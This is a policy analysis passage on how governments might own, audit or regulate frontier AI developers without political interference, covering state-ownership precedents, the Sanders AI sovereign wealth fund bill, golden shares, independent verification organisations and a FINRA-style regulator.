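The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries. Stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often governors changed was a much better predictor of inflation. Argentina's law gave its governor a four-year term, but governors lasted about a year on average because they customarily resigned when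 the government or the finance minister changed.

In a 2007 comparison of 16 Western European regulatory agencies, the political scientist Martino Maggetti concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. An agency's age, its links with regulators abroad, and the number of parties whose agreement a government needed also seemed to matter. The sample was small, and much of the evidence came from asking people who dealt with the agencies.

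Hanretty and Koop are more favourable to legal protection, finding that it shields the heads of regulators from a change of government. But they judged independence largely by whether heads kept their posts, and a head who does whatever ministers want will keep the post too. The two studies can both be right if legal protection prevents dismissals without making heads more willing to defy ministers. The finding that well-protected agencies attract more party appointees supports this explanation.

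Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues offered an explanation in 2008 of why the results vary so much. They found that reforms to make central banks independent reduced inflation mainly in countries where the limits on politicians were neither very strong nor very weak. Politicians under strong limits had not been abusing monetary policy much before the reforms, while governments under weak limits ignored the new law or got round it.

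Some American agencies relied on convention instead. Gorsuch noted that the laws governing the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission contain no removal protection, yet for decades presidents behaved as if they did. That convention did not prevent the election commission from losing its quorum in 2025.

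## Publicly owned companies and investment funds kept at arm's length from ministers

A government that owns part of an AI developer could use ownership rules, as well as protected officials, to keep politicians from interfering in it. Under arm's-length ownership, ministers set published goals for a company but do not choose its managers or make its business decisions. Many governments have promised to run their companies this way but have kept that promise unevenly.

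### How arm's-length ownership works

The usual standard is the *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, which revised them in 2024. The guidelines bind nobody. Put in order, their main recommendations are:

1. The government publishes its reasons for owning the company and the goals it expects the company to meet.
2. A single ownership office votes the state's shares. It is separate from the officials who regulate the industry.
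3. That office nominates directors through an open procedure based on merit. Politicians who can materially affect the company's business stay off the board.
4. The board appoints the chief executive and supervises the business, and ministers stay out of management.
5. The company publishes audited accounts, and the ownership office reports publicly on how the state's companies are doing.

A government can follow all five steps and still drop them after the next election if only its own policy requires them. Whether the steps last therefore depends largely on who has to agree before anyone can change the rules.

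### Two Canadian pension managers

CPP Investments manages more than C$700 billion for the Canada Pension Plan, to which most workers outside Quebec belong. By law, it must seek the highest return it can without undue risk of loss. After the finance minister consults the provinces, the federal cabinet appoints the directors for terms of up to three years and may dismiss them only for cause.

Major changes to the plan or to the investor's governing law need an act of Parliament and the consent of the provinces, under this formula:

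consenting provinces ≥ ⅔ of all provinces, and their population ≥ ⅔ of the provinces' total population.

Canada has ten provinces, so the first condition requires the consent of seven. The usual formula for amending Canada's constitution also requires seven provinces, but together they need to have only half the population. Ontario has nearly 40 percent of Canadians, so it can block a change to the pension investor by itself.

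In March 2024 more than 90 business leaders published a letter urging Canada's finance ministers to get pension funds to invest more at home. The federal government asked Stephen Poloz, a former central bank governor, to look for ways to encourage this. By the end of the year the government had proposed looser limits on the funds' Canadian holdings and some public money to invest alongside them, but no quota. The formula was probably only one reason it didn't propose a quota, since the pension funds and many economists also opposed one.

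The formula does not stop a province from leaving the plan if it sets up a comparable one. Alberta's government has explored leaving since 2023, when it published a consultant's estimate that the province was entitled to more than half of the plan's assets.

Alberta's public investment manager, AIMCo, also had a professional board and a commercial purpose, but the provincial cabinet alone could remove its directors. On 7 November 2024 it dismissed the entire board, and the chief executive and three other executives also lost their jobs. The finance minister, Nate Horner, became the sole director. About two weeks later the government named Stephen Harper, a former Conservative prime minister of Canada, as chair.

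Horner gave reasons that could be checked. The government said that between 2019 and 2023 fees to outside managers had risen by 96 percent and wage costs by 71 percent, without better returns to match. An owner is entitled to act on figures like these, and voters know whom to blame if the new board does worse. Nor did an electoral swing cause the change, since the United Conservative Party had governed since 2019. But a government with a much worse reason could have done the same, because the cabinet did not have to convince anyone else that replacing every director was the right answer to high costs, and the public employees whose pensions AIMCo invests had no say.

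### Brazil's ban on recent party officials

After the corruption scandal at Petrobras, Brazil's Congress passed a law in 2016 that barred ministers, legislators and party leaders from the boards and top management of state companies. It also barred anyone who had helped to run a party or an election campaign in the previous 36 months.

In December 2022, after Lula had won the election but before he took office, the lower house voted to cut the rule's 36 months to 30 days, but the Senate did not take up the change. A party allied to Lula also challenged the law in the Supreme Court, and in March 2023 Justice Ricardo Lewandowski suspended parts of it. His ruling allowed ministers and people who had recently left party posts to join boards immediately. He reasoned that the law discriminated against people for taking part in politics. That objection has some merit, because a blanket ban excludes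 competent people as well as cronies.

The full court upheld the restrictions in May 2024 but let appointments made during the suspension stand. The new government therefore had about 14 months, early in its term, to fill posts without the restrictions. A country that copied the ban for an AI company could close this gap by providing that any appointment made while the ban is suspended ends if the courts later uphold the ban.

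### Norway's oil fund

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's oil income abroad. It is worth around $2 trillion and owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Parliament sets the broad strategy, the finance ministry writes the investment mandate, and the central bank manages the money and votes the shares. The fund publishes its votes five days before each company's annual meeting. A separate Council on Ethics recommends which companies to exclude, and the central bank's board decides.

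This arrangement keeps ministers out of individual investment decisions, but the fund still became an issue in the 2025 election campaign. In August a newspaper reported that the fund owned part of an Israeli company that services fighter jet engines. Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg asked the central bank for a review, and within days the fund had sold its shares in 11 Israeli companies. Later that month it excluded five Israeli banks and the American manufacturer Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel had used in the Palestinian territories. The US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the decision.

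Stoltenberg then warned that the ethical rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large American AI developers that supply the Israeli government, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which owns Google. These are among the fund's most valuable holdings. In November 2025, after Labour had won re-election, parliament voted to suspend new ethical exclusions while a committee worked on new guidelines to propose in 2026.

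Defenders of the Norwegian design can point out that the minister never ordered a sale, and that parliament changed the rule openly, so voters could see who had done it. Still, the state suspended an ethical rule when it threatened to become expensive, which is awkward for the design. The fund held only small stakes in these companies, and a government that owned half of each would have a much stronger reason to hesitate before enforcing such a rule.

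### Senator Sanders's bill

Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics. They would have to issue new shares to the government until it owned half their stock. In an example from the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, halving existing owners' stakes. The government would receive half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes.

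Half the votes would often be enough for control, because some private shareholders don't vote. If the holders of 80 percent of the private shares voted at a company's annual meeting, the government would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or about 56 percent. The bill directs the fund to elect as many directors as its shares allow, which at a large listed company could mean most of the board.

**Appointment.** A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, located in the Treasury Department, would vote the shares. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists of candidates for four seats, and the speaker of the House would supply the lists for the other three. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, described the nominees as coming from "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress", but the two leaders would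 have to consult senior members of the other party on only five of the seats and would not have to accept their suggestions. When one party holds the White House and both chambers, its leaders would control every stage of the process. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but the leaders could fill the other three seats with sympathetic independents.

Commissioners would serve five years. The first seven would all get full terms, which would end at roughly the same time, so the president then in office could replace nearly all of them at once. Staggering the first terms would fix this without any drawback.

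The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, so a commission could defend almost any vote by citing one of them. One majority might block a model to protect jobs, and the next might rush its release to keep the company solvent. Canada's pension investor has a much narrower purpose, so it is easier to tell when its managers have departed from it. The directors the commission chose would also be immune from lawsuits for advancing the goals, even at the other shareholders' expense. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) calls this a "warped recasting of fiduciary duty". Other shareholders would lose a check on a politically motivated board.

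**Coordination.** The commission could not vote its shares in a way that coordinated how rival companies compete. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this rule when every government director has the same goals. If a court did enforce it strictly, the rule might stop the commission from making several developers delay a dangerous kind of model together. The power to impose a joint delay is one of the better safety arguments for owning part of every developer.

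The bill's best protections include independent funding and public voting records. The commission would pay its costs out of the fund, so Congress could not withhold its funding through the annual budget. It would also have to publish its votes at least every quarter.

**Dismissal.** The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court held in *Slaughter* that Congress could not use the same wording to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission. A president who fired a commissioner for other reasons would probably win in court, because the commission would use public property to pursue policy goals set by Congress, from inside a cabinet department. A defender of the bill could still argue that voting shares is a business activity and not an exercise of executive power, a term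 the Court left undefined.

If so, the party cap would offer little protection. A president with four allies on the commission could dismiss the other three members. The bill sets no quorum, and under the common-law rule the remaining four could still act. A president who inherited a commission with four opponents could dismiss them, but the remaining three would lack a quorum until the Senate confirmed someone from the congressional leaders' lists. A hostile Senate could delay that for a long time, and meanwhile nobody could vote half the shares of the country's largest AI companies.

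The simplest way to give such a fund more distance from the president is to bar its governing board from voting the shares it owns. Congress did this with the retirement savings plan for federal employees, and private investment managers vote the plan's shares instead. The same rule would protect AI developers from the president, but it would also defeat Sanders's purpose, which he describes in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* as "the ability to stand up and say no".

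Congress could instead distribute the shares among funds owned by the states. Six states already run sovereign wealth funds, according to the bill's findings, and no president can dismiss their trustees. An election in one state would affect only that state's block of votes. This would come closest to the Canadian arrangement, though a later Congress could still change the law without the states' consent.

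BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists a single sponsor for the bill and no action since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. It also faces a constitutional objection unrelated to the commission. The legal scholar Ilya Somin considers taking half a company's stock without compensation to be confiscation, even if Congress calls it a tax, and Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) share his view in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*.

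### Donated shares, Intel and US Steel

The other American arrangements involve much smaller stakes, or none in the ordinary sense.

| Arrangement | Government's holding | Who votes or consents | What the terms rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% of each company | Seven commissioners | A statute, if passed |
| OpenAI's idea | About 5% of each company | Not publicly settled | Possibly a statute |
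| Intel | About 10% when acquired | Commerce Department, usually siding with Intel's board | A contract |
| US Steel | One special share | The president or an official the president names | A contract and the company's charter |

OpenAI first approached the White House about a government stake more than a year before the idea became public, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). A 5 percent stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation. OpenAI has separately proposed a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen a share in the growth from AI.

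A 5 percent stake can't outvote the other shareholders, so a hostile administration could do little harm through its votes alone. The larger problem is that companies would be donating to their own regulator. Huddleston and DeHaven of the Cato Institute argue that no such deal is truly voluntary when the government also decides a company's contracts, antitrust cases and permits. The companies might also expect something in return. If Congress did not write the terms, one administration could agree not to vote the shares and the next could try to renegotiate.

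The Intel deal of August 2025 contains the most detailed promise of government restraint. The government converted $8.9 billion in grants, most of them promised under a 2022 law to support chipmaking, into a 9.9 percent stake in the company. It took no board seat or special information rights, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received an option to buy another 5 percent, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories.

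These terms limit what the government can do as a shareholder, but it had influence over Intel before it owned any shares. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump, the deal followed, and Tan kept his job. A passive stake would not stop the next president from making a similar demand.

The government has already used its golden share in US Steel, which the company issued in June 2025 to win approval for its takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel. Fortune (2025) reported that US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, send production or jobs abroad, or close factories. The veto is unusually personal. According to Spotlight PA (2025), the charter requires consent from "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while he is president,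 and from the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. A later president would have to act through the heads of those departments but could dismiss both of them, so the difference is mostly formal.

In September 2025 US Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, without laying off any of the roughly 800 workers, but it reversed the decision within weeks. WTTW's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision* (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the company that Trump would use the golden share, and that the White House then took credit for the reversal. The company would not discuss it. The veto worked as a private threat, so there was no formal order with reasons that a court or a later government could examine. An administration with a golden share in an AI developer could stop or hurry a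 release in the same way, possibly without the public ever hearing of it.

The share has also affected people who are not party to the agreement. Labour experts quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026) thought it gave the steelworkers' union an advantage in contract talks, because the company had already promised the government that it would protect jobs and investment. One of them, Alvin Velazquez of Indiana University, called it "a wild card" under a president who is not consistently pro-union. In November the two sides reached a tentative deal that includes $4.5 billion of investment at unionised sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). It isn't clear how much the golden share contributed to the deal.

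In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the tax law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah nevertheless wants the government to have a golden share in the leading AI firms. He argues that control matters more than revenue, partly because AI companies seldom pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money. He compares the leading developers to the public utilities of the early twentieth century, whose prices and services the state supervised closely. The comparison supports strong oversight, but utility regulators worked mainly through published rates and hearings, whereas a president can use a golden share's veto with a phone call.

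### Nationalising the leading developers

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders go furthest, arguing in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two companies if they fail, because their staff and products are too useful to lose. They think the companies may never make enough money to survive, because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while cheap or free rivals are close behind.

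They would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress, and local or regional public utilities would run the computing. They would lower researchers' pay to civil service levels. They cite Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that already run public AI laboratories, and expect public models to be more open and free of advertising.

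Readers who replied to the essay had two main objections. Some saw no reason for taxpayers to rescue failed companies when other firms could buy their assets. Others did not trust the current administration, or any administration, to run AI for the public good. One reader liked the idea in principle but thought it suited countries with a better record of public enterprise.

The second objection is more serious here, because the essay relies on "democratic control" without explaining who would appoint the laboratories' directors or what would happen when the other party won. Such an agency would need funding from Congress every year and, after *Slaughter*, the president could normally dismiss its leaders at will. Huddleston and DeHaven also worry that a government with a large ownership stake could dictate what a model may tell its users, including whether it may criticise the government.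 That danger is greater under full nationalisation, because no private directors or shareholders would remain to object.

The US Energy Department's national laboratories offer a partial solution. Universities and companies run most of them under multiyear contracts, and the scientists at those laboratories are not federal employees. A similar contract for AI development would put some distance between a president and the people who train the models, though the department would still choose the contractor and the projects.

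The condition for nationalisation is far from being met. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever, and investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day.

### When one government is both owner and regulator

Under all these proposals, the government that profits from AI companies would also decide what they may sell. Huddleston and DeHaven warn that a regulator may avoid enforcing a rule that would lower the value of the government's shares, that a purchasing office may favour companies the government partly owns, and that a president may present political pressure as care for the public's investment. Avi-Yonah recounts that Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, who ran the Biden administration's chip subsidies, asked whether officials would act "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders" in the case of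 Intel.

Other industries provide some evidence for the first danger. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities under two American environmental laws. The public ones broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them, even though many belonged to local governments while state or federal officials enforced the law. However, most of the public facilities were not meant to make a profit, and regulators may simply have been reluctant to take money from a town's water budget.

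The Sanders bill would extend the conflict to voters. It would make 5 percent of the fund's value available each year, and Sanders hopes to use the money for direct payments. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, as he estimates, that would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. If regulators blocked a major model and the fund lost a tenth of its value for a year, each person's payment would fall by about $100. Because the bill bases the payment on the fund's average value in a single year, people would notice quickly, perhaps just before an election. Averaging over five years, as Alaska does to set the limit on withdrawals from its fund, would soften the effect. Sanders has acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit yet, so Congress might also press them to start paying dividends, which would leave them less to spend on safety.

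Supporters of public ownership can answer that private shareholders also want profits and have less reason than a government to care about harm to the public. Avi-Yonah adds that voters may blame a government that owned part of a company and failed to prevent a disaster. This incentive works best for harms that are visible and easy to trace. Fear of blame could also lead the government to play down a danger it had overlooked as an owner.

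The OECD's remedy is to give the two jobs to different officials. The American government combined them in US Steel's case. In an official letter, Trump gave the veto to William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, whose agency also calculates anti-dumping duties on the foreign steel that competes with US Steel's. Trump appointed another Commerce Department official to the company's board. If the government took a similar share in an AI developer, Commerce would be a natural place to put it, and the department already contains the US AI testing center and the office that enforces export controls on AI.

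Moving the shares to another department would reduce the conflict in daily decisions, but both departments would still answer to the same president. A non-voting stake spread across the whole stock market would reduce it much further, because the government would gain little from protecting any one developer. It would also give the public a share of AI's profits but almost no control over what the companies build, so any control would have to come from regulation.

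## Auditors and standards bodies outside government

Regulators need to know what AI developers' models can do, but the people who test the models don't have to work for the government. Since *Slaughter* let the president dismiss the heads of most federal agencies, several American proposals would give the testing, and sometimes the rule-writing, to private bodies that the president does not appoint.

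### Measuring and deciding

Andrew Freedman makes the argument most plainly in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*. He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification. He divides AI governance into a technical job, measuring how dangerous a model is, and a political one, deciding how safe it must be and what happens to a developer that falls short. Elected officials would keep the political job, while private testers would do much of the measuring against thresholds set by Congress or a regulator and report to the US testing center. He argues that if states, Congress and the public can all use the same findings, no administration can suppress an inconvenient one.

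Wilf-Townsend reaches a similar position with more reservations. He thinks complete independence is neither achievable nor desirable, because such an important industry should answer to the public. He mainly wants to give officials fewer chances to interfere. They would deal with an auditor when granting or reviewing its licence, rather than directing its daily work, and could end its contract only through a formal process. National security reviews would stay with the executive branch.

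The two jobs are harder to separate than Freedman suggests. One tester may fail to make a model write malware in a week where another succeeds in two months, so deciding how long to try involves a judgment about acceptable risk. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, add that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Results often come without a stated margin of error, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model. A rough division of the two jobs is still better than none, because voters can't sensibly choose a malware test.

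### Licensed verification organizations

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a licensed private body that audits AI developers' safety practices. Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers that submitted to a government-authorised body would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A developer could also leave an overseer it disliked, which is a serious weakness if the aim is safety.

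In late July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to Wilf-Townsend. Connecticut's new AI law creates a pilot programme for state-approved independent verification organisations (IVOs). A president can't dismiss the officials who run either scheme, though Congress could override both laws.

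A bipartisan group in Congress led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would have the US testing center certify IVOs. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain one, and the center would receive the audits. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced this part of the draft in the House as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

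The bill puts a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of the licensing. Only "very large" developers would need an IVO, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Somewhat smaller developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, but the auditor would not need a licence.

An IVO would have access to unredacted records and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, giving the developer less chance to soften the wording before the under secretary sees it. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a redacted version.

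If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model after consulting the under secretary, even if the under secretary disagreed. An order based on a preliminary finding would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

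In an emergency, then, private experts would do the measuring and a politician would make the decision. The bill blurs that division in ordinary audits by having the IVO judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is the kind of choice Freedman wants to leave to elected institutions. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for not "baking detailed technical standards into law". That flexibility is valuable when tests become outdated so quickly, but Congress could leave the methods open and still set the acceptable level of risk.

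Politics would still influence IVOs, mainly through licensing. The commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will, would appoint the under secretary. The under secretary would have to revoke a licence on certain findings, for example that the IVO had lost its independence from the industry or that new technology had made its methods obsolete. The under secretary would also have to revoke it if models the IVO verified were not safe enough, unless the IVO had warned the developer and recommended adequate fixes. "Obsolete" is open to interpretation, so an administration that wanted gentler audits could use that ground to remove a strict IVO and then license a lenient one.

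The under secretary could also order an extra assessment of a developer at any time. This makes sense after an accident, but an administration could use it to harass a company it disliked. As a partial check, Congress's Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry, but the bill does not require it to assess their independence from the administration.

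### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act each developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it. The Gujarat experiment cited by Wilf-Townsend tested a similar arrangement. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan began studying 473 factories with the state's pollution regulator in 2009. About half the factories kept hiring their own auditors, as the law then provided. Those auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but independent technicians who measured the same chimneys found that 59 percent did.

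The other factories had randomly assigned auditors, paid from a common pool. Technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year the researchers paid auditors more for accuracy. The auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Pollution at those factories fell modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the old system's problem was its incentives more than a shortage of honest auditors.

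The reforms came largely as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. A chimney reading is also much easier to check than a judgment about a developer's safety practices. But a government testing body could rerun a random sample of an IVO's model tests, and the FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order new assessments to validate earlier findings. The bill doesn't provide for random assignment or a common pool.

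Having developers pay IVOs may do even more harm in AI because there are so few developers. If three IVOs had two developers each as clients, an IVO that lost one would lose half its income. Freedman expects competition to reward the IVOs that are best at finding risks, and he would withdraw accreditation from any that lost its independence. But when the companies under audit choose the IVO, competition may reward whichever finds least. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated.

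The FRONTIER Act would also make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would enter the business, because one mistake could cost them billions. But the immunity removes one of the usual reasons for auditors to be careful, and leaves the loss of a licence controlled by a political appointee as the main penalty for bad work.

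Nguyen and colleagues propose splitting the funding by purpose instead. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, while only non-industry money could fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluations. The companies would promise funding and access to their models in the same multiyear agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Neutral money is hard to find, because government grants would again depend on budget politics, and some of the largest donors to AI safety research have also invested in AI companies.

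Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December, but those auditors will have less protection than any of these proposals would give them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent directors receives everyone's reports. The auditor therefore reports to the board of the company that hired it. Trump called the accord morally binding, but even the board review is tentative. The White House wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is that the companies "will aim to" hold the committee's meeting by 31 January.

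A voluntary accord still leaves room for political influence. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, so the company now discusses its safety controls with an official from the other side of its lawsuits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord. He and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These ties don't prove that the task force will treat either company unfairly, but outsiders will find it hard to tell unless the companies publish their auditors' findings and the standards the auditors used.

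### An industry-funded regulator on FINRA's model

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The industry pays for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Such a body is called a self-regulatory organization, and Congress has created similar ones for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

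On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body to test frontier AI models, with independent technical experts on its board. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of deploying them in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the version of the report in Claims Journal, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing Bessent's plan, but Trump had not yet seen it, and the regulator's funding was undecided.

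The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised Hassabis's proposal. The June export order had given them good reason to want a predictable regulator, though companies welcoming their own regulator is also grounds for suspicion. The September accord did not create such a body. Trump said at the time that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not name any members.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) works out the details that both plans leave open. The law would require every American developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations to join the organization. The organization would test models before deployment, including those that developers use only internally, and audit how developers train and monitor them. A developer could appeal a ruling to the organization's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal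 court.

A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the organization, and the statute would set upper and lower limits on the levy. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the biggest sellers and also build AI models, so some of the companies paying the levy would also be regulated. Still, they would have little leverage over the organization's income if they couldn't refuse to pay.

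FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Thomas would likewise give independent governors a majority of two or three, with staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove a member. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the sitting independents and the industry governors. Thomas hopes this would select people both sides respect. But on a board the size of FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block any candidate, and over the years the independent seats might go to people the industry finds comfortable. Nguyen and colleagues call a related worry about FINRA "composition drift".

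Politics would still affect the organization through its supervising agency, which Thomas would build around the US testing center. He accepts that the agency's attitude will follow the party in power. The agency would approve the organization's rules and budget, could veto incoming governors, and could write a rule itself if the organization failed to produce an adequate one. A hostile administration couldn't dismiss the board, but it could reject every rule, veto every new governor and hold the budget to the legal minimum.

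To limit this, Thomas would require public comment, stated reasons and court review when the agency and the organization disagree over rules. Congress could also let governors stay in office until their successors take over, so that vetoes could not empty the board. Existing law offers a model for the ultimate sanction. The SEC can revoke a self-regulatory organization's registration only on statutory grounds and after notice and a hearing.

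All this requires an act of Congress. Thomas suggests the president could start sooner by sponsoring a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act and buying only from companies that follow the resulting standards. A later president could end that arrangement unilaterally.

### The accounting board that changes with the president

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a discouraging precedent. Congress created it in 2002, after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. By law it is a private nonprofit corporation. Its staff are not federal employees, its money comes from fees on listed companies and brokers, and its five members serve staggered five-year terms. But the SEC appoints the members, approves the board's rules and budget, and, since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, can dismiss members at will.

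The board's leadership has changed after each of the last three changes of party in the White House. In December 2017, the SEC named five new members to the board. The SEC's chair at the time was Jay Clayton, who now leads the task force on the AI accord. Under Biden, the SEC dismissed the board's chair, William Duhnke, in June 2021 and later appointed a mostly new board. In July 2025, with Trump back in office, the next chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new head. House Republicans had also tried that year to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the provision violated the Senate's budget rules.

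There was a better reason than party politics to replace the entire Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2017. Board employees had leaked confidential inspection plans to KPMG, one of the firms the board inspected, and some of them had hoped to work there. KPMG later paid a $50 million penalty. The episode is also a warning about industry capture, because the board's private status and separation from the civil service did not prevent the leaks.

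FINRA's leadership has been much more stable. Robert Cook became its chief executive in 2016 and kept the job through the changes of administration in 2017, 2021 and 2025. The SEC supervises both bodies but does not appoint FINRA's governors. Two organisations are too few to prove that this explains the difference, and politicians may simply be less interested in rules for brokers. Still, the contrast suggests that a private legal form gives a body little protection if the government chooses its leaders.

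On that reasoning, Thomas's board would be safer than the PCAOB. Under the FRONTIER Act, no president could choose the IVOs' staff, but a political appointee would control their licences, so the IVOs would be only partly insulated.

### Constitutional limits on private regulators

American courts use the private nondelegation doctrine to limit how much public power Congress may give to private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Courts have since generally accepted private rule-makers if a government agency has the final say. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that the Federal Trade Commission had too little control over the private authority that regulates horse racing, and Congress responded by giving the commission power to change the authority's rules. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably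 could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the case.

Freedman answers that IVOs would not exercise government power, because they would only measure, as financial auditors and product-safety laboratories do. This argument is persuasive for an IVO that reports to the government, but would be much less so if a developer needed the IVO's approval before releasing a model.

A self-regulatory organization faces two opposite legal risks. If the supervising agency has too little control over the rules, a court may find an unlawful handover of public power, so Thomas's proposal would let the agency approve and edit them. But if the government also chooses the board, a court may treat the organization as part of the government, as the Supreme Court did in 1995 with Amtrak, the passenger railway. *Slaughter* might then let the president dismiss the governors. The safest design would therefore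 let the organization appoint its own board and give the agency final approval of the rules. Thomas's proposal comes close to this, although Congress or a committee that included politicians would have to choose the first independent governors.

### A government that ignores the findings

A reader replied to Freedman's essay by asking what would make an administration abide by a measurement it disliked. The reader pointed out that in June the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models over a single reported jailbreak, and that it would not have waited for auditors to agree.

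The FRONTIER Act would partly protect developers from a government that wants to act against the evidence. According to Trahan's office, its emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The commerce secretary would have to give reasons for an order and, if the developer requested a hearing, justify it there. A court could then review the order, and the developer's lawyers could cite the IVO's reports as evidence. Officials could still try to restrict the model on some other ground.

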